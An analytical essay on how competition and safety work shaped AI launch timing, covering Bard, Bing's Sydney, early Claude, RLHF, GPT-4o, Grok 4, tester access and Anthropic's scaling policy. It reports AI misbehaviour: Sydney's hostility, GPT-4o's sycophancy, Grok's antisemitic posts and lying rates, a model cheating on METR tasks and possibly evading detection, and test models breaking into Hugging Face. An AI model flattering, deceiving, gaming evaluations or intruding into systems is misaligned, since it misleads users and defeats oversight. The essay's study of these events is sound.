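Google had a chatbot for years before the public could use one. Its researchers described Meena in a 2020 paper, and the team wanted to release it at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. A former product manager said in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* that Google's leaders refused because Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. The team improved the system and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, presented two prerecorded conversations with it, but executives still would not allow a public demonstration. Two of its main developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left late that year to found a chatbot company, Character.

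Blake Lemoine, an engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, said that Google again considered releasing a version of it in May 2022, at the company's annual conference. He said that Google decided against it after his claims caused controversy among staff.

Safety was only one of Google's reasons for holding back a chatbot. Executives also worried about the company's reputation and search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion. Some employees remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users goaded it into racist replies. A company with a profitable search engine has more to lose from a chatbot that invents facts than a start-up does, so Google might have waited even if nobody had cared about harm to the public. About three years passed between the Meena paper and the release of Google's first public chatbot,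 but nobody can say how much sooner Google would have released one without safety concerns.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and warned in its launch announcement that it sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers and sometimes followed harmful instructions. Google was worried about the same kind of fault, and in December Pichai and Jeff Dean, its head of AI, were still telling staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*.

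### Bard

The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that in the weeks before Christmas, Pichai decided that Google would prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had to persuade the executives who reviewed the safety of new technology to go along. In late January, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Google had declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessments of potential harm. According to an internal memo quoted in CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors*, the LaMDA team was told to prioritize a response to ChatGPT over other projects.

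On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that drew on the LaMDA work. The next day Microsoft presented its own chatbot inside the Bing search engine.

Futurism reported that Google asked about 80,000 employees to test Bard. In *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Insurance Journal, one tester called Bard "a pathological liar", and others said that its instructions for landing a plane would lead to a crash and that its scuba diving advice could kill someone. Nearly 7,000 people saw a note in February that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Other employees, however, thought the safety checks worked well and considered Bard safer than competing chatbots, according to InsideHook's summary of the same investigation.

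In March two Google reviewers recommended blocking the release of Bard. Their director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks, according to two people quoted in Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Gennai disputed this. She said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks to the document. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

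Google said that it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, and there is no reason to doubt it. But that progress had not led to a release, and in December the company still cited wrong answers as a reason for caution. Less than two months later it announced Bard, which also gave wrong answers, and it did not claim to have fixed the problem. Google told reporters that it often reconsidered the conditions for releasing products and, given the excitement about chatbots, wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect.

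ChatGPT may have made waiting riskier for Google, because people might start using a chatbot instead of a search engine. It probably also reduced the reputational risk of releasing a chatbot, without any work on safety, since millions of people had now seen one make things up and had kept using it. Even if it didn't, ChatGPT's launch explains the timing of Google's release much better than anything Google had learned about its own model. Safety concerns did affect the form of the release, which Google limited to some users and described as an experiment.

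### Bing and "Sydney"

Microsoft's case is different because ChatGPT came from its partner, OpenAI, in which it had invested $1 billion in 2019. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided in the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. Competition still mattered, but Microsoft was the challenger in search, which Google dominated, and a chatbot in Bing was a chance to take some of that market. Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune that the speed of the launch caught Google off guard.

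About ten months before Bard's release, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in writing that the technology behind the company's planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking, Communications Today reported. Microsoft told Digital Trends in February 2023 that it had been testing a chatbot called Sydney, based on earlier models, for more than a year. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney was rude and would not accept correction. Fortune (2023) reported that it had told the user "you are irrelevant and doomed".

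Microsoft noticed the complaints and spent months adjusting its models to stop such aggressive replies, according to The Star's *Microsoft was tuning AI months before disturbing responses arose* (2023). It released the new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February anyway, and the behaviour returned. In one long conversation, the chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him and that he was not happily married. Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per conversation and fifty per day because long conversations seemed to confuse the chatbot (Windows Central, *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft*).

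That limit took days to introduce. If Microsoft had found it during the earlier trials, it could have launched a safer product with almost no delay. Better safety research would then have changed the product but not the 7 February launch date, as the objection from competition predicts. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an email that spring that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about faults the company could fix after launch. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, even if its lead is sometimes only a matter of weeks.

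### The early Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT existed. Its *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, dates the first version of Claude to the spring of 2022 and says the company chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, dates the decision to that summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, told Perrigo that he had wanted to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He repeated this in February 2026, in an interview covered by NDTV, and added that a race would have left too little time to make such systems safe.

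The race began anyway, and Perrigo estimated that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. By March 2023 the company had begun to deploy Claude. It explained that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

Anthropic had not announced that it had solved any safety problem. It had waited because of the effect a release would have on other companies, and ChatGPT had already had that effect. Competition therefore removed Anthropic's reason for waiting rather than forcing the company to ignore it. Making Claude itself safer would not have addressed the worry about a race, so this delay is a poor fit for both Dai's argument and the simple picture of a company that gives in to pressure. The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for restraint, but its March 2023 explanation agrees with what Amodei said later.

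One forum commenter guessed, with only about 30% confidence, that OpenAI built ChatGPT in large part because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If that is right, Claude helped start the race that Anthropic was trying to prevent by keeping the model private.

### How human feedback made a product

The events so far support the objection, since rivals' launches influenced Google's and Anthropic's timing, and Microsoft launched despite known faults. But ChatGPT depended on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers had helped to develop.

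A language model trained only on web text continues whatever text it receives. If asked how to boil an egg, it may answer, or it may produce more questions like those on a cooking forum. Developers who use RLHF usually turn such a model into an assistant in three steps.

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
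3. The first model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, the difference between two scores gives the chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. In the third step, the developer trains the model to maximise

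average score − β × (distance from the model after step 1)

where β sets how strongly the training penalises change. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

This training made models much easier to use. OpenAI reported in early 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Users no longer had to phrase a request as the beginning of a document, and the model was more likely to refuse a dangerous or offensive request. Both changes were useful to companies that wanted to release a chatbot without repeating Microsoft's experience with Tay.

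RLHF works best on visible problems, such as insults, because people can only mark down the faults they notice. It can also reward a wrong answer that sounds right. This weakness matters for Dai's argument because RLHF makes a model look ready before it makes the model trustworthy.

Under the simple rule for release dates given earlier, a developer that won't delay release for safety work releases a model as soon as it is otherwise ready. RLHF made chatbots ready sooner, because a model that doesn't answer the user's question is not a finished chatbot. Safety research of this kind therefore speeds up release even at a company that would never wait for safeguards. People who raise the objection from competition overlook this because they treat safety work as separate from the product.

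### The dispute over RLHF

In January 2023, Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging what a model does, so researchers had to get basic human feedback working before they could try to fix its deeper problems. He didn't think all research on RLHF was beneficial, and warned against treating progress on it as progress on alignment.

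Christiano argued that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers, the first of the three steps, worked nearly as well, and developers could fix many obvious faults with cruder methods. He also thought that without RLHF, people would have underestimated what models could do, so progress would have been slower at first and more abrupt later.

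A critic who replied to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which the critic thought differed from GPT-3 in little except RLHF. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of research funding would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, and attributed most of that success to RLHF.

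The $10 billion is a guess, and the critic gives RLHF too much of the credit. OpenAI had been selling access to models trained with human feedback since early 2022 without starting a race. ChatGPT added a newer underlying model, a conversational format and a free public website. But Christiano's claim that the commercial effect was small is also hard to accept, because a chatbot that often ignored questions or insulted people would probably not have attracted an estimated 100 million monthly users. It is unclear whether imitation alone would have produced a good enough chatbot at about the same time.

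Another commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* doubted that the safety researchers had made much difference, because other people would have developed RLHF or something equally good. The commenter pointed to John Schulman, who already specialised in reinforcement learning and whose team built ChatGPT. This is the objection from competition, applied to rival researchers instead of rival companies. It is plausible, but the safety researchers' work could still have affected timing. If Schulman's team would have needed another six months without that early research, then the research brought ChatGPT and the race that followed forward by six months.

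Anthropic defended RLHF on different grounds. It argued that its later safety methods, including Constitutional AI, would have been impossible without RLHF, and that developers might invest more in safety if they saw evidence that alignment research makes models more valuable. The same evidence also gives them a reason to release models sooner. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that it had to avoid letting safety-motivated research speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

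Dai's argument and the objection to it therefore both describe part of what happened. Human feedback helped OpenAI build a chatbot that people wanted to use, which probably brought ChatGPT's launch forward. Google had a chatbot by 2020 and kept improving its safety, but it announced Bard in February 2023 because OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Microsoft was about to present Bing.

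## GPT-4o and Grok 4: launches in 2024 and 2025 with safety questions open

OpenAI had no published safety framework when it released ChatGPT. By the spring of 2024 it had one, the Preparedness Framework, under which staff rate how far each new model could contribute to a catastrophe. The company had said it would not release a model rated "high" or "critical" on any of the risks it assessed. GPT-4o, which works with speech and images as well as text, was the company's first big chance to apply the framework.

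### GPT-4o in May 2024

Google planned to show new AI features and preview a model about as capable as GPT-4o at its developer conference on 14 May 2024. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI knew of these plans and scheduled the GPT-4o launch for 13 May to draw attention away from Google. OpenAI denied this and said only its own safety and readiness checks determine its release dates.

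Testers carried out the framework's evaluations in one week, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted. One of Kahn and colleagues' sources said the evaluations took nine days, with working days of more than 20 hours. The safety teams asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the commercial teams' objections, but said this date could not change. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

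OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the team said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

This reply is worth taking seriously because the team had rehearsed for weeks and had evaluators waiting in several cities. According to the system card (a developer's safety report on a model), quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, outside experts had also been looking for faults in earlier versions since early March. The squeezed week therefore covered only the final tests for catastrophic risks. But the outside experts continued until late June, six weeks after the launch, and Kahn and colleagues reported that OpenAI had not fully finished or verified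 its own tests by launch day, when it had only a preliminary judgement that the model was safe.

The team also had a fallback plan, agreed with company leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A serious finding would have delayed the newer version but not the 13 May launch, so OpenAI was prepared to delay a model for safety as long as it had something else to show that day. It also held back some of GPT-4o's multimedia features at first to continue its safety work on them.

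After the launch, a safety researcher told colleagues that GPT-4o might deserve a "high" rating for persuasion, its ability to change people's minds or get them to do things. That rating would have barred its release. OpenAI blamed a flaw in the later tests and kept its official rating, which it called "borderline medium". Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. By the time anyone raised the result, the public had the model, so OpenAI had to decide whether to withdraw a successful product rather than whether to delay one. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that in April of that year the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

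Better safety methods would probably not have changed the date of this launch. If researchers had found a way to do three weeks of testing in one, OpenAI would still have launched on 13 May, because Google's conference was on 14 May. It would just have known more about its model, as the objection from competition predicts. But Murati's earlier delays show that OpenAI sometimes waited when no rival had an event the next day. Those delays fit the short-delay version of the objection and suggest that a company tolerates less delay when a rival is about to act.

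Held said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. In September 2024, four months after GPT-4o came out, the company launched o1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. Kahn and colleagues heard similar complaints about this launch. Some employees thought o1 was neither consistent nor safe enough, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted a quick release, largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Two members of the board's safety committee defended the launch and praised the company's "rigorous evaluations". The pressure in this case came from a funding round, which puts pressure on a company even when no competitor has announced anything.

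### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) reported that users had seen it support delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update got through the company's checks.

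Part of the cause was a change to the training method described in the previous section, in which a model learns to produce answers that score well. OpenAI added a new score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose, for illustration, that an honest answer gets 8 points from the main score and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. Training on the main score alone favours the honest answer, but the flattering answer scores higher overall if users' ratings count for more than half as much as the main score.

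The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried it by hand thought it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's model spec discouraged such behaviour.

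When its experts' vague doubts conflicted with the figures, OpenAI went with the figures, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was a poor check for flattery because OpenAI judged it partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had used in training. People who enjoyed the flattery would have approved of it in both training and the trial.

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
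|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Finished releasing it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI did not mention a competitor in its explanation. The update was routine, and the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch, so waiting another week would probably have done the company little harm. The episode is better evidence of the software industry's practice of releasing first and fixing later than of the effect of competitive pressure.

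It also supports the selective version of the objection. Until then, the safety tests that could block a launch at OpenAI had mostly concerned harm done by malicious users. The company also measured how often its models made things up or deceived people, but mainly to track progress. These well-known problems were legible in Wei Dai's terms, since any executive could understand them, but the halt assumption did not apply because they were not holding up launches. Reducing a model's tendency to make things up would therefore have been unlikely to get an OpenAI release through the launch checks sooner, though it might have made the product ready sooner.

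OpenAI then promised to treat deception, unreliability, made-up answers and personality faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was an expert's impression and the user trials looked good. It also planned to add a test for sycophancy and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers. If the company keeps these promises, such problems can delay a release, so solving them sooner can bring it forward. Dai's argument would then apply to work on these problems, which it did not cover before April 2025. The policy change also supports his advice to make neglected problems legible, although it took a public embarrassment to prompt it.

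### Grok 4

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, the day after its existing chatbot had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The posts came from an earlier model. According to the company's apology, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a faulty update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. One of them told the chatbot that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as xAI explained in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). xAI paused the chatbot's replies and removed the old code.

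Elon Musk and his team did not mention the posts during their hour-long presentation of Grok 4, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), though Musk had addressed them earlier that day. They described the model as better than people with doctorates in every subject and announced more products for August and September. The next day, OpenAI gave an outside tester its first version of GPT-5, and it released the model four weeks later. There is no public evidence that xAI chose its date because of GPT-5, but a long delay would have put Grok 4's launch in competition with GPT-5's.

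The new model soon had related problems. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the earlier posts and answered "MechaHitler". When users asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk thought. xAI fixed both faults by changing the model's instructions. Testers could not have found the first fault before 8 July, because the jokes did not exist yet, but delaying the launch until a few days after that date might have exposed it.

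xAI also published no system card at the launch. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that the company had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about its models' capabilities and risks. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had done them properly. Boaz Barak of OpenAI noted that even the Chinese company DeepSeek published such reports, according to Futurism. Both critics worked for competitors, and Google and OpenAI had themselves released models before the matching reports. But anyone could check that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but did not give the results.

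xAI published the results on 20 August, six weeks after the launch, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). On a written test of practical virology, Grok 4 scored 60% to 71%, depending on the version, compared with 22% for human experts. On a test of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, it scored 44% to 47%, compared with 38% for experts. xAI had added filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons, and it judged the overall risk to be low. When researchers pressured the model to lie, it did so 43% of the time.

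These scores make Grok 4 the most serious of the three cases. A model that beats experts at virology questions could help someone make a pathogen, although xAI stressed that such tests measure knowledge, not the risk itself. The company did not give the date it installed the filters. If they were in place on 9 July, xAI may have dealt with the danger so quickly that it never had to decide whether to wait. A filter that screens requests on one subject is much quicker to make than a reliably well-behaved model. Earlier research on such filters could then have brought the launch forward without any visible delay, so the record would not show Dai's effect. If xAI installed them later, the case strongly supports the objection.

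xAI's later conduct was mixed. In late August it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 72% of the time on the same test of honesty, although the company's own risk framework set the limit at 50%. It argued that people would use the model mainly for programming. In September, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reported that the company had tested that model's safety before release. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, still gave xAI a failing grade in July 2026, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

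Safety concerns did little to deter customers, so Grok's reputation gave xAI little commercial reason to delay deployment. Microsoft found Grok 4 less aligned than other models it offered directly through its cloud service, but listed it anyway. The Pentagon award came five days after the launch. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) also noted a separate arrangement that let every federal agency buy xAI's products. In a February 2026 letter published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026), senators objected to a plan to run Grok inside the Defense Department's network. A month later, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the department was reportedly giving xAI access to classified systems after the National Security Agency had found security concerns particular to Grok. Warren (2026) relied mostly on press reports and was a long-standing critic of such contracts,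 but the purchases themselves were not in dispute.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time and money it spent on safety tests, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in March 2023, but some had only days for the new o3 model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that, according to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

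Part of the contrast may come from the starting point. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT started the race. If competition shortens the delay a developer will tolerate, later models should get less testing time than GPT-4 did. But GPT-4 was a much bigger step beyond its predecessor than many later models were, which could also explain a drop.

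The figures for outside testers show a less steady trend. miclchen compiled them from developers' and testers' reports with the help of an AI model and checked a sample. They cover only models for which someone had disclosed how long testers had access. In the table, METR is a non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own, the UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio specialises in biological risks.

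| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
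| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The time METR had to test OpenAI's models rose from about one week to three during 2025, while the press was reporting cuts in testing time. METR had at least 15 days with o3, while other testers complained of having only a few. The Future of Life Institute (2025) put the longest continuous access any outsider had to GPT-5 at two to three weeks. By early 2026, the disclosed periods were again mostly about a week or less. Under a code of practice the European Union published in July 2025, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations.

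Limited access for outside testers has already left some safety questions open at launch. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the right experiments would have taken significant time. The UK institute could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own tests had confirmed them. In September 2026, Anthropic gave the institute no access to one new model before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), several testers complained that they were getting days instead of weeks, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, explained that testers have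 to stay on good terms with the companies because access is voluntary.

More time before release would not resolve every safety question. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model could finish half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate ranged from about 11 hours, if cheating counted as failure, to more than 270, if it counted as success. METR added that ordinary pre-release testing cannot confirm that a model has not simply learned to avoid detection, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

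Neither side has said much about how short tests affect Dai's argument. Leaders learn of many problems only through testing. A company that gives its testers a week may sincerely intend to hold back any dangerous model and still release one, because the danger would have taken a month to find. Competition would then have kept its leaders from learning of the problem before launch, rather than made them ignore a problem they understood. At such a company, research that makes testing faster is unlikely to bring the release forward, since the week is already fixed, and may delay it by uncovering faults in time.

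### Withdrawal as an alternative to delay

Some developers defend early release by arguing that they learn most from real use. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told Axios in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Mehdi but argues that companies should keep products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe.

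The sycophancy episode gives some support to Mehdi's side. OpenAI's tests had missed a fault that became obvious within three days of public use, and the company removed it about a day later. A delay without a test for sycophancy might have achieved nothing. Whether this approach is reasonable for other faults depends on how much of the damage a withdrawal can stop. As an illustration, let p be the chance that a model has a serious fault, h the harm it does each day, t the number of days before the developer notices the fault and withdraws the model, and L the damage that a withdrawal cannot undo:

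expected harm = p × (h × t + L)

If p is 10%, h is 1 and t is 5 days, a fault that does no lasting damage has an expected harm of 0.5. A developer that would lose more than this by waiting will release the model and watch for faults. If L is 1,000, the expected harm is 100.5, and withdrawing the model twice as fast only reduces it to 100.25.

Better monitoring and quicker withdrawal make t smaller. These measures are valuable, but they also make an early release seem less risky, which can reduce the delay a developer will tolerate. Safety work can therefore also bring a release forward when the developer wasn't waiting for a solution. This is reasonable for faults like flattery, but it becomes dangerous if leaders get used to relying on withdrawal and then do the same with a model whose faults cause lasting damage.

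OpenAI quickly restored the old model, but this could not reverse any decisions users had already made on the new one's advice. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Grok later provided a clearer example of lasting harm, because an update cannot remove images that people have already copied. Researchers cited by Warren estimated that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children.

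Withdrawal also gets harder as more people depend on a model. When OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users objected, and Altman told Platformer that the company had "screwed some things up" by cutting off access abruptly. A company that has published a model's parameters, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, cannot withdraw it at all.

### From moderate harms to severe ones

All three launches went ahead despite open safety questions, so they are evidence against the halt assumption as a general rule. But none of them shows leaders releasing a model they expected to cause a catastrophe. Many OpenAI employees expected GPT-4o to pass its tests, nobody thought a flattering chatbot would kill large numbers of people, and xAI rated Grok 4 as low risk. These cases are consistent with the reply that developers did not wait because their models "just aren't that dangerous", though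 Grok 4's virology scores weaken that reply somewhat.

The cases are a better guide to how companies behave before they know how dangerous a model is. When a rival has an event the next day or investors are deciding whether to invest, a company is likely to shorten its tests and may assume from the start that the model will pass. This habit does limited damage when the worst outcome is brief embarrassment. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, the same week of testing could lead to a mistaken release that nobody can reverse. The habit can change, however. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed its GPT-6 Astra model in August 2026 while it strengthened its security.

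Withdrawing a model after release also does not prevent harm that happens before release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, responded that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", since a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal tests. For such a model, testing just before the public launch comes too late, whether it lasts a week or a month.

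## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and why it was dropped in 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models' abilities. This meant holding back dangerous models before launch and, if necessary, stopping their training. No company had published a safety framework of this kind before. Eleven others had done so by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, which researches AI governance.

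Anthropic's pledge put in writing the assumption that a developer would halt, at least for the worst dangers. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026 and gave competition as one of its main reasons.

### How the pledge worked

The policy covered catastrophes, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the American levels for handling dangerous germs. Its models in 2023 needed only ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

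The procedure had four steps.

1. Anthropic tested a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective compute quadrupled, and every three months to catch later improvements. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that would have produced the same model without better training methods.
2. If the model reached a warning level and the next level's protections against theft were ready, Anthropic switched them on and carried on training.
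3. If they were not ready, it paused training and checked whether the test had been too cautious. If the warning was right, training could not resume until the protections existed.
4. Before anyone used the model, inside or outside the company, Anthropic also needed safeguards against misuse, and world-class experts had to try to get round them and fail.

Anthropic aimed to set the warning level so that a model at that level would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test could have at most four times as much effective compute by the next, so it would still need a further 1.5-fold increase to become dangerous.

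Under the simple rule for release dates, Anthropic was promising to tolerate an unlimited delay for these dangers. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it expected the ASL-3 requirements to become a real constraint within a year or two. But the board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company. One critic later argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can rewrite the commitment at any time.

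### Exceptions for reckless rivals

The 2023 policy had a narrow exception. In a footnote, Anthropic rejected a broader one, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception, which remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025.

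| Policy | When the exception applies | What the company may do | What it must also do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, is scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops it, and AI would help to stop it | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and make its case public as far as possible |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Another frontier developer has passed a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and seriously endangers the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
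| OpenAI, from April 2025 | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, avoid meaningfully adding to the risk of severe harm and stay more protective than the rival |

Williams and Freund conclude that the broader exception made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Anthropic was no longer committed to delaying indefinitely, because a reckless rival could give it grounds to proceed. Anthropic could have acted on a rival's expected progress, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has actually made a release.

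Anthropic's justification was that its own model would add little to a danger that already existed. This is more convincing for some dangers than for others. A terrorist who can already get help from one unguarded model gains little from a second. But if the danger is that a model will act against people on its own, each additional model adds to the risk. If two models each independently carry a 2% risk, the total is almost 4%. Neither company's clause distinguished between these cases.

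### Claude Opus 4

The pledge had its first serious test with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. The company could no longer show that its new model was safely below the threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had not shown that the model was above the threshold either, but the policy required it to act as if the model were. It launched the model with the ASL-3 safeguards and announced no delay.

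The pledge may have led Anthropic to finish its safeguards sooner, so that they were ready by the release date and did not change it. Neither side of the dispute over timing had allowed for this outcome.

The timing fits. Anthropic was already preparing ASL-3 measures in September 2023. In October 2024, according to its log of changes to the policy, it published a plan for four layers of protection against misuse: limits on who could use which version, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). It had a working system seven months later.

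Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea behind such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's, calls this effect a forcing function. He says Anthropic's researchers prioritized classifiers largely because the policy pressured them to make models resistant to jailbreaks. Many departments then had to help make the classifiers work. Engineers had to build them into the products and keep them fast and cheap to run, while other staff dealt with customers whose harmless questions had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that partners selling the models ran the same checks. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, only some teams would have made this a priority, leaving the whole system weak.

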